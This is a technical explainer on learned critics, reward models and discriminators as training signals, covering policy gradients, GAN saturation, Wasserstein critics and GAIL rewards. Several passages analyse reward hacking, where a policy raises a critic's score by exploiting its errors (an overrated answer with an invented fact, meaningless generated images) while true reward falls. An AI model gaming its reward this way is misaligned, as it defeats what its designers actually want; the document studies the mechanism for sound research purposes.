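# How informative learned critics and reward models are as training signals for the policies they supervise

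## What a learned critic is and how a policy learns from it

A learned critic is a machine-learning model whose scores serve as the training signal for another model, called the policy. The policy is a probability distribution over outputs or actions. For example, a chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and a robot's policy assigns one to every possible movement of its joints. The critic scores what the policy produces, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise those scores.

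Designers use critics mostly because they cannot write down exactly what they want. Chess has an exact reward because the rules determine who won, but nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a convincing picture of a face. The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the critic's score, which stands in for it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that a reward function is often only a proxy, whether learned by a model or written by hand.

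### Four kinds of critic

A discriminator learns to tell the policy's outputs from real or expert examples. To train a program that draws faces, for example, designers show the discriminator a mix of photographs of people and the program's drawings. The discriminator estimates the probability that each picture is a photograph, and this estimate is the picture's score, so designers don't have to define what makes a face look real.

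A reward model learns to score how good an output is, usually from pairs that people have ranked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in which two language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the person comparing the replies preferred the second. Liu and colleagues explain that such pairs are collected because people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

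A value network predicts the total future reward from a state or an action. In a chess program, it takes a position and returns the expected result of the game. This is useful even when the true reward is known, because that reward may arrive forty moves too late to guide the current move. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts value networks with models that learn from fixed labels of right and wrong answers. A value network's targets typically come from on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current policy, so they change whenever the policy does.

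A judge is a language model, prompted or specially trained, that grades outputs in text. For example, it can pick the clearer of two draft emails. Lambert's textbook reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt tells the judge to weigh the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail of two answers, and to ignore their order and length. The judge should give a brief explanation and end with a verdict for one answer or a tie.

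### From comparisons to scores

Ranked pairs do not come with numbers attached, so training a reward model needs a rule for turning choices into scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. The loss for one pair is

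$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is higher by 1, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31; if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. The scoring model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer.

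The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so training determines only those differences. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that a designer can add any constant to all the scores under one prompt, and a different constant under the next, without changing the loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking of answers within a prompt. Scores of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore give no indication of which answer is better. A critic fitted directly to numerical ratings leaves less room for such shifts, because its loss penalises scores that are too high or too low across a whole prompt.

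### Two routes from critic to policy

Suppose the critic is a smooth function and the output is a list of continuous numbers, such as the pixels of an image. The training algorithm can then ask how the score would change if each number in the output moved slightly, and pass that answer back through the policy by the chain rule. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, call this the pathwise derivative. If the policy makes its output $y$ from its parameters $\theta$ and some random noise $z$, and the critic's score is $f$, then

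$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta f(y(z,\theta))\big].$$

The critic passes back a slope for every coordinate of the policy's output. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, that is 12,288 numbers, each giving the direction in which one value should move.

The other route needs no slopes. The algorithm draws outputs from the policy, records the critic's score for each, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely:

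$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[f(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more probable, and the score only sets how far to move. Statisticians call this the score-function estimator, and in reinforcement learning it gives the policy gradient. The algorithm normally subtracts the average score first, so outputs that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged and, as Schulman and colleagues note, generally makes the estimate much less noisy.

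The policy gradient carries far less information per sample, because it uses one number for the whole output, which doesn't show which part earned the score. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, describe it as ignoring the local geometry of the score entirely. When a policy adds smooth noise to a mean that it controls, and the score is also smooth, the two formulas agree on average and differ only in how noisy their estimates are. According to Schulman and colleagues, the policy gradient is usually noisier, and its variance grows, often linearly, with the number of sampled dimensions.

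The policy gradient makes up for this by working where the pathwise derivative cannot. Suppose a policy draws a number from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and a critic returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. The critic's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the pathwise derivative is zero on every sample. The policy gradient gives the correct result, which is that moving the mean upwards raises the expected score at a rate of 0.24. A related problem arises with language models, which pick discrete tokens (words or fragments of words). The sampling step breaks the chain of derivatives between the critic's score and the policy's parameters. Training language models against reward models and judges therefore normally uses the policy gradient, with a single number for a reply of perhaps hundreds of tokens.

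A critic's slopes can also be badly wrong even when its scores are accurate. If the true reward is $x$ and a critic returns $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, its scores are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 while the true slope is always 1. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) use a pathwise method that differentiates a value network with respect to the action. In a toy experiment, they moved Gaussian policies uphill on a two-dimensional test function, once by the policy gradient and three times by pathwise derivatives, which were taken from the true function, an accurate learned copy and an inaccurate one. All three pathwise runs were much steadier than the policy gradient. But steadiness is useful only if the slopes point the right way, and the researchers conclude that the method needs either the true function's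 gradients or a strong learned substitute.

### The gradient for one answer

The policy gradient becomes easy to follow when the policy has only a handful of possible answers and one adjustable number, called a logit, for each. Let $z_y$ be the logit of answer $y$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

Raising one logit makes its own answer more likely and every other answer less likely. In symbols, the derivative of $\log p(y')$ with respect to $z_y$ is $1-p(y)$ when $y'=y$ and $-p(y)$ otherwise. Put this into the policy gradient and average over the answers the policy might draw. The cases with $y'=y$ contribute $p(y)\,r(y)$, and the term $-p(y)$, which is present every time, contributes $-p(y)$ times the average reward $\bar r$. Together,

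$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial z_y} = p(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

The bracketed term is the advantage: an output's score minus the average score of the policy's outputs for the same prompt. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) contains a short proof for the general case with many states. Subtracting the average cancels any constant added to every score under a prompt, so it doesn't matter here that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves that constant undetermined. Multiplying every score by ten, however, multiplies the gradient by ten.

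In practice, trainers can't compute the average over all possible replies, so they estimate it with a value network or with the mean score of several replies to the same prompt. The formula is an idealisation because a real language model has no separate logit for each whole reply. Its replies share parameters, so an update to one also affects others.

Because of the factor $p(y)$, an answer that the policy rarely produces has little effect on the policy, even when the critic is perfect. Mei and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. The policy gives the best answer a probability of $2\epsilon$ and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two. Its expected reward is nearly 1 below the best possible, but the gradient's length is at most $3\epsilon$. When the best answer has a probability of 0.2%, the length is about 0.0024.

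### No signal and wrong signal

In this example, a prompt has four possible answers, A to D. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their true rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so the worst answer is the most likely. The policy's average true reward is $0.3\times0.2 + 0.2\times0.6 + 0.1\times1 = 0.28$. The table compares the gradient from the true reward with the gradients from two imperfect critics.

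| Answer | Probability | True reward | Gradient | Flat critic's score | Gradient | Score from critic wrong on A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.112 | 0.50 | −0.004 | 1 | 0.128 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.024 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.144 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.064 | 0.52 | 0.002 | 0.6 | −0.016 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.032 |

With the true reward, probability flows on average from A and B to C and D, but the update from a single draw is much cruder. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the effect of one sample. The sampled answer's logit moves by $1-p$ times its advantage, and each other logit moves the opposite way in proportion to its probability, so the changes sum to zero. Drawing D, with an advantage of 0.72, raises D's logit by 0.648 (times the step size) and lowers the others by 0.288, 0.216 and 0.144. C's logit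 falls along with B's even though C is a good answer, and only further draws correct this.

The flat critic ranks all four answers correctly, so a pairwise test would find no mistakes. Its gradient points in nearly the right direction, but the gradient's length is 0.0049, about 30 times smaller than the true reward's 0.150. With the same small step size, the true reward therefore rises about 31 times more slowly than it would if the policy trained on the true reward itself. In this setting the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the scores over the policy's answers, which is 0.01 for the flat critic and 0.32 for the true reward. A later theorem on reward variance gives a related limit for language models. Random error in the scores makes the flat critic's signal worse, since an error of 0.02 is larger than the gap between neighbouring answers.

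Now suppose the critic is right about B, C and D but scores A at 1, as it might if A were a fluent reply containing an invented fact. The average score becomes 0.68 and the gradient is larger than the true one, so training on this prompt will look healthy. One update with a step size of 1 raises the average proxy reward to 0.72 but lowers the average true reward from 0.28 to 0.27. If training continues until the proxy reward stops rising, the policy stops producing B and C. A started four times as likely as D and stays at least that far ahead, so the true reward ends at 0.2 or lower.

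The damage from a critic's error depends on how often the policy gives the misjudged answer. If the critic overrates an answer by 1, it adds $p(1-p)$ to the gradient on that answer's logit, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer. This is 0.24 for A, but only 0.001 for an answer the policy gives once in a thousand draws. An error on a rare answer is therefore nearly harmless until training makes the answer common. That helps explain why this failure can be delayed with reward models for text, with the true reward rising for a while before it falls.

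KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, and it is zero when the policy hasn't changed. In the example, a policy that always gave answer A would be $\log(1/0.4)\approx 0.92$ from the start, and one that always gave D would be $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ from it, so the good answer, D, is further from the start than the bad answer, A.

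Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors while the true reward stalls or falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if the proxy orders every policy as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant critic gives a gradient of zero. The flat critic above is hackable even though its ranking is correct. Switching from a policy that gives A 51% of the time and C 49% to one that always gives B raises the proxy reward from 0.5098 to 0.51 but cuts the true reward from 0.294 to 0.2.

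## Discriminators that classify perfectly and stop teaching, 2014 to 2017

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, a design now called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator $G$, which is the policy here, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training data. The generator learns from the pathwise derivative, which is the gradient of $D$'s output passed back through the image to $G$'s parameters, whereas later imitation-learning agents received discriminator scores as rewards. If $D$ is flat around the generated images, the pathwise derivative is zero and the generator learns nothing.

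### The two-player loss

Both networks train on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

$$\min_G \max_D\; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Suppose the generator is frozen. At a given image $x$, let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of the real data and $p_g(x)$ that of the generator's output. The best value of $D(x)$ maximises $p_{\text{data}}\log D + p_g\log(1-D)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

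$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

For example, $D^*$ is 0.75 for an image that is three times as likely under the data as under the generator. Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),$$

where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and reaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ when they don't overlap at all. A generator trained against a perfect discriminator would therefore minimise this divergence, and the only minimum is an exact copy of the data distribution, where $D$ is ½ everywhere. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the result with the same proviso, that the discriminator is optimal.

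In practice Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one training step for $D$ with one for the generator, because training $D$ to its optimum after every generator update would have taken too much computation and led to overfitting. They also noticed that early in training the generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with near certainty. The loss $\log(1-D)$ then saturates, meaning that it is nearly the same for all of these images. Let $a$ be the discriminator's logit, its output before the final sigmoid. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, which is only −0.001 when $D=0.001$. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead, whose slope is $-(1-D)$, or −0.999 in the same case. Researchers now call $\log(1-D)$ the minimax loss and $-\log D$ the non-saturating loss.

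### Why a perfect discriminator exists

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, observed that the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. This contradicts the theory, which implies that a better discriminator would give the generator a better gradient.

Their explanation begins with geometry. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into the 12,288 numbers of a small colour image. Whatever its parameters, its images lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the larger space, just as a line on paper has no area. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for networks built from standard layers. For real images, they cite strong empirical evidence that natural data also lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

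Two thin surfaces in a large space typically overlap very little, just as two curves on a page cross at isolated points and two sheets in a room cross along a line. They can coincide over a whole stretch only if they match exactly there, and a small random shift of each surface destroys such a match with probability 1. The intersection then makes up a zero share of each surface, so a randomly drawn image, real or generated, has zero probability of lying on it.

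This makes a perfect discriminator easy to construct. If the surfaces are a distance $\delta$ apart, let $D$ be 1 within $\delta/3$ of the real surface and 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated one, and let it change smoothly in between. This $D$ classifies every image correctly, but it is constant in a small ball around each image, so its slope there is zero. If the surfaces cross, the same construction works with balls that shrink towards the crossing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ in both cases, even if the surfaces are so close that the generated images look excellent.

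A trained network only approximates this $D^*$. Arjovsky and Bottou suppose that its value and slope, taken together, are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect ones everywhere. They also let $M$ be a bound on the root-mean-square sensitivity of the generated image to the generator's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\log(1-D)$ is the slope of $D$ times this sensitivity, divided by $1-D$. On generated images both $D^*$ and its slope are zero, so the slope of $D$ is at most $\epsilon$ and $1-D$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. Hence

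$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The gradient is at most about 1% of $M$ at $\epsilon=0.01$ and about 0.01% at $\epsilon=0.0001$. This bound depends on the assumption about slopes, because a discriminator can classify every image correctly and still be steep near some of them.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015. They trained generators for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze each one and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminators reached an accuracy of 1 to numerical precision, in some cases within 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were very good. The generator's gradient under the minimax loss shrank quickly, by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. A designer using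 this loss therefore has to stop training the discriminator after its gradients become accurate but before they vanish.

### The unstable alternative

Switching to $-\log D$ brings a different problem. When both distributions have densities and the discriminator is optimal, Arjovsky and Bottou show that a generator step on this loss follows the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}).$$

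The minus sign means the second term pushes the two distributions apart. In this direction, the KL term heavily penalises images that look fake but barely penalises the generator for leaving out whole kinds of image. This would help explain mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces convincing images of only a few kinds.

For thin surfaces, they treat the discriminator's errors as random noise. The gradient of $-\log D$ contains the slope of $D$ divided by $D$. Both are zero on generated images if the discriminator is perfect, so if it is imperfect, the ratio is one small error divided by another. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, the ratio has a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The updates would then be centred on zero, but occasionally one would be enormous.

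That is a crude model. Gaussian noise around zero would make the probability $D$ negative half the time, and Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption. Their measurements are better evidence. As they trained discriminators against the frozen generators, the $-\log D$ gradients grew drastically and became noisier, except where the GAN had already converged. Updates with these gradients visibly lowered image quality.

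### Two points a distance t apart

If all the real data sit at 0 on a line and all the generated data sit at a different point $t$, the average distribution $m$ puts half its probability on each point. The KL divergence from either distribution to $m$ is then $\log(1/0.5)=\log 2$, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $t \neq 0$. It drops to 0 only at $t=0$. Its derivative with respect to $t$ is therefore zero wherever $t \neq 0$, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated point.

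The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is probability mass times distance. Here all the mass must move a distance $t$, so the Wasserstein distance is $t$ and its derivative is 1. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) draws the same contrast for a distribution shifted by $\theta$.

In practice, the generator learns from the discriminator's slope rather than from the divergence itself. If $t=1$ and the discriminator's logit is linear with steepness $w$, then $D(x)=\sigma\big(w(\tfrac12-x)\big)$. Training the discriminator to convergence makes $w$ grow without limit, because a steeper line always classifies the two points more confidently. The table gives the slope of each generator loss at the generated point. A positive slope means that the loss falls as the point moves towards the data.

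| Steepness $w$ | $D$ at the generated point | Slope of $\log(1-D)$ | Slope of $-\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.93 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 20.0 |

Both losses move the generated point in the right direction. But as the discriminator improves, the minimax loss's gradient shrinks toward zero, while that of $-\log D$ grows with $w$. The direction stays correct only because the logit is linear, and a deep network's logit may slope in many directions around an image.

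### Remedies

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to the real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ coordinates turns a thin surface into a cloud with a positive density everywhere,

$$p_{X+\varepsilon}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_X}\!\left[\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\,e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}\right],$$

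so no discriminator can separate the two distributions perfectly. In the two-point example, the divergence between the noisy distributions is about $t^2/8\sigma^2$ when $t$ is small, and this does have a useful slope. At $t=\sigma$ it is 0.11. At $t=10\sigma$, however, it is within about a millionth of $\log 2$, so the noise has to be comparable with the gap that the generator must close. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing it gradually during training. They also show that the generator's gradient must pass through the noisy images. Otherwise the discriminator can ignore errors that lie exactly on the generator's own thin surface, and the generator can lower its loss by producing meaningless images, a form of reward hacking.

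*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) changes the loss itself. Computing the Wasserstein distance directly is impractical, but it has an equivalent form that a critic network $f$ can approximate:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)].$$

The condition $\|f\|_L\le1$ means that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so its scores for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them. The critic outputs any real number, with no sigmoid or logarithm. In the two-point example, the best critic is $f(x)=-x$, whose slope stays at −1 however far apart the points are. Training this critic to convergence therefore improves the signal, whereas training to convergence with the minimax loss worsens it.

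To keep the slope bounded, *Wasserstein GAN* clips every weight of the critic to the range $[-c,c]$ after each update, with $c=0.01$ and five critic updates for each generator update. The paper itself calls clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the condition. A large $c$ makes the critic slow to train, and a small one can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, so the critic minimises

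$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big].$$

The points $\hat x$ lie at random places on straight lines between real and generated images, and the recommended $\lambda$ is 10. The penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1 because the ideal critic has a slope of 1 along the paths on which mass moves.

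Also in 2017, Mao and colleagues proposed the least-squares loss. The discriminator minimises $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(D(x)-1)^2]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[D(G(z))^2]$ and the generator minimises $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(D(G(z))-1)^2]$, where $D$ is now an unbounded score. If a generated image scores 0, the slope of the generator's loss with respect to that score is −1, so the loss no longer saturates there. But the best discriminator is still $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, so when real and generated images lie on thin surfaces, the flat, perfect discriminator remains optimal.

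Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the slope through the network's weights. It replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. With common activation functions, whose slope is at most 1, no layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, and the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. This works with any loss, though it doesn't remove every problem. With a logit limited in this way, the minimax push in the two-point example is 0.38 at $t=1$ but only 0.000045 at $t=20$.

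### Evidence against the divergence account

These remedies could work even if the theory that inspired them were wrong. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) argue that many criticisms of "standard" GANs apply only to the minimax loss, while the usual implementations use the $-\log D$ loss. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow likewise describes the minimax game as mostly of theoretical interest.

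Fedus and colleagues built a case where minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence should fail. The real data lay on a line in a space of many dimensions, and the generator could only produce points on another line. In one demonstration the lines started out parallel, so they shared no points and the divergence gave no useful gradient. A GAN with the non-saturating loss still moved its line onto the data. They note that a single success refutes the claim that the task is impossible. They attribute the success to $-\log D$ amplifying small differences in the discriminator's output, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

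Their other results are consistent with much of Arjovsky and Bottou's practical warning. With 5 discriminator updates per generator update the gradients didn't vanish, but with 100 the non-saturating GAN fitted the data worse than with 1, 5 or 10. Its fit could also get worse as the number of dimensions grew, and it was the most sensitive of the tested variants to settings such as the learning rate. So the theorems seem to describe a discriminator after long training, and ordinary GANs seem to learn because their discriminators are trained much less than that.

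Fedus and colleagues also added gradient penalties to the non-saturating loss, although the Wasserstein argument for the penalties doesn't apply to that loss. The penalties made training more stable and improved the samples on artificial data and images. With one discriminator update per step, the penalized networks performed about as well as Wasserstein networks that needed five. The benefit of the penalty therefore doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance.

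Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured how well a critic with a gradient penalty estimates the Wasserstein distance. They computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic on the two sets for 300,000 updates, whereas a critic normally gets ten or fewer before the generator changes again. The trained critic's estimate, corrected for its actual slope, was still about ten times too small.

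A more accurate critic led to worse images. With another training method, the critic's loss closely matched the distance between batches of real and generated faces, but the generated faces were blurry, while the inaccurate gradient-penalty critic led to realistic ones. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute this partly to small batches and partly to the distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel. They found that a batch containing only the average face was closer, on average, to a random batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces was. A generator that minimised this distance exactly would therefore be pushed towards blurry averages. Larger batches are not a practical fix, because the researchers extrapolate that reducing the error to 0.1 for a simple 20-dimensional distribution would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

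This undermines the idea that Wasserstein GANs succeed because their critics measure a better distance, though it doesn't contradict the two-point example, where distance along the line is what matters. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute part of the success to the limit on the critic's slope, and in their own small experiment the limit also helped the non-saturating loss. They also cite a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, which tried seven GAN losses on four datasets with 100 random settings each. No loss was consistently the best, and with good settings the non-saturating GAN came close to or outperformed the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

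### The losses in 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combine two older ideas in a GAN they call R3GAN. The discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, and if higher scores mean more realistic images, its loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x)-D(G(z))\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the real image as the winner. When the discriminator scores images separately, a single boundary can divide real from fake, and the generator can get all its images scored as real by moving them just across it, which leads to mode collapse. Comparing generated images with individual real images keeps a boundary near each real image.

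The loss also includes two penalties on the discriminator's slope, $R_1$ on real images and $R_2$ on generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2.$$

These penalties pull the slope towards 0, whereas the earlier gradient penalty pulls it towards 1. Once the generator matches the data, any remaining slope would push it away again, so the discriminator should be flat at the end of training, even though a flat one is harmful early on. The penalties are also related to input noise. For the original GAN loss, *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes a gradient penalty by Roth and colleagues as an analytical approximation to adding noise to the samples.

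Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on StackedMNIST, a dataset of digit images with 1,000 equally common kinds. The full loss recovered all 1,000. The original loss with both penalties was stable but recovered only 693. With $R_1$ alone, both losses diverged early, as the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. $R_1$ alone satisfies the conditions of their convergence theorem, but the theorem covers only training that starts close to the solution, so it doesn't rule out this divergence.

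On photographs of faces, the loss mattered much less than the architecture. Huang and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. They stripped the widely used StyleGAN2 of its special features, which gave a distance of 12.46. Their loss reduced this to 11.65, and a modern architecture reduced it further to 7.05, so the loss accounts for about 15% of the improvement. They suspect that the old architecture limited the benefit of the loss, and they argue that stable training made the new architecture possible. After full training and tuning, the final model reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

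*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) later used R3GAN to generate embryo images and described it as one of the most robust GAN variants. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested it on large text-to-image tasks or on images above 64 by 64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs.

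## Discriminators as rewards for imitating agents, 2016 to 2026

An image generator can learn from the discriminator's gradient because only the generator's own differentiable layers lie between its parameters and the image. A walking robot's policy outputs motor commands, which a simulator or the physical world turns into movement, usually without providing derivatives for backpropagation. Imitation-learning agents therefore use the discriminator's output as a reward and train by reinforcement learning.

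Imitation learning means copying an expert from recorded demonstrations, with no reward from the environment. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors then carry the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by inferring a reward that explains the expert's behaviour and then training a policy to maximise it. However, many such methods must repeatedly run reinforcement learning to completion while inferring the reward.

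### The imitation loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the inferred reward with a discriminator that they trained alongside the policy. Their method, GAIL, repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, which gives a batch of state–action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes a training step on these pairs and the expert's.
3. The discriminator's output for each of the agent's pairs becomes that pair's reward.
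4. The policy takes a policy-gradient step towards higher total reward, with a limit on how far it may move in KL divergence.

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define it as the probability that the pair came from the agent.) The discriminator trains on the GAN objective, with state–action pairs in place of images. Its optimal output is therefore $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the agent visit the pair. A policy trained against the optimal discriminator would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two visit distributions.

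Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations they supplied. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with an arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

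The policy's update uses the discriminator's scores for the agent's samples but not for the expert's. The policy gradient makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the agent's average, so the discriminator is useful only if its scores differ between the agent's samples. Its accuracy at telling agent from expert, even if perfect, doesn't measure those differences.

### Turning a probability into a reward

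Researchers have mostly used three reward formulas: GAIL's $-\log(1-D)$, $\log D$, and the sum of these two, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals the discriminator's logit. The sum is often called the AIRL reward, after adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a 2017 method that used it. All three rise with $D$, so they rank samples identically, but the gaps in reward between samples differ greatly from one formula to another.

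| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.002 | 0.002 | −6.21 | −6.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

Early in training, an agent might produce one movement with $D=0.001$ and another with $D=0.002$. The discriminator rates the second as twice as likely to be the expert's, but GAIL's reward differs by only 0.001 between them, while the other two forms differ by about 0.69. GAIL's reward has the shape of the minimax GAN loss, and $\log D$ has the shape of the non-saturating one. Near $D=1$, $\log D$ is instead the form that hardly distinguishes good samples from very good ones.

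Many implementations divide the advantages by their standard deviation over a batch, which would enlarge a gap of 0.001 if every sample in the batch were similarly poor. This division doesn't help if the batch also contains a sample with $D=0.5$, because that sample's reward of 0.69 dominates the standard deviation.

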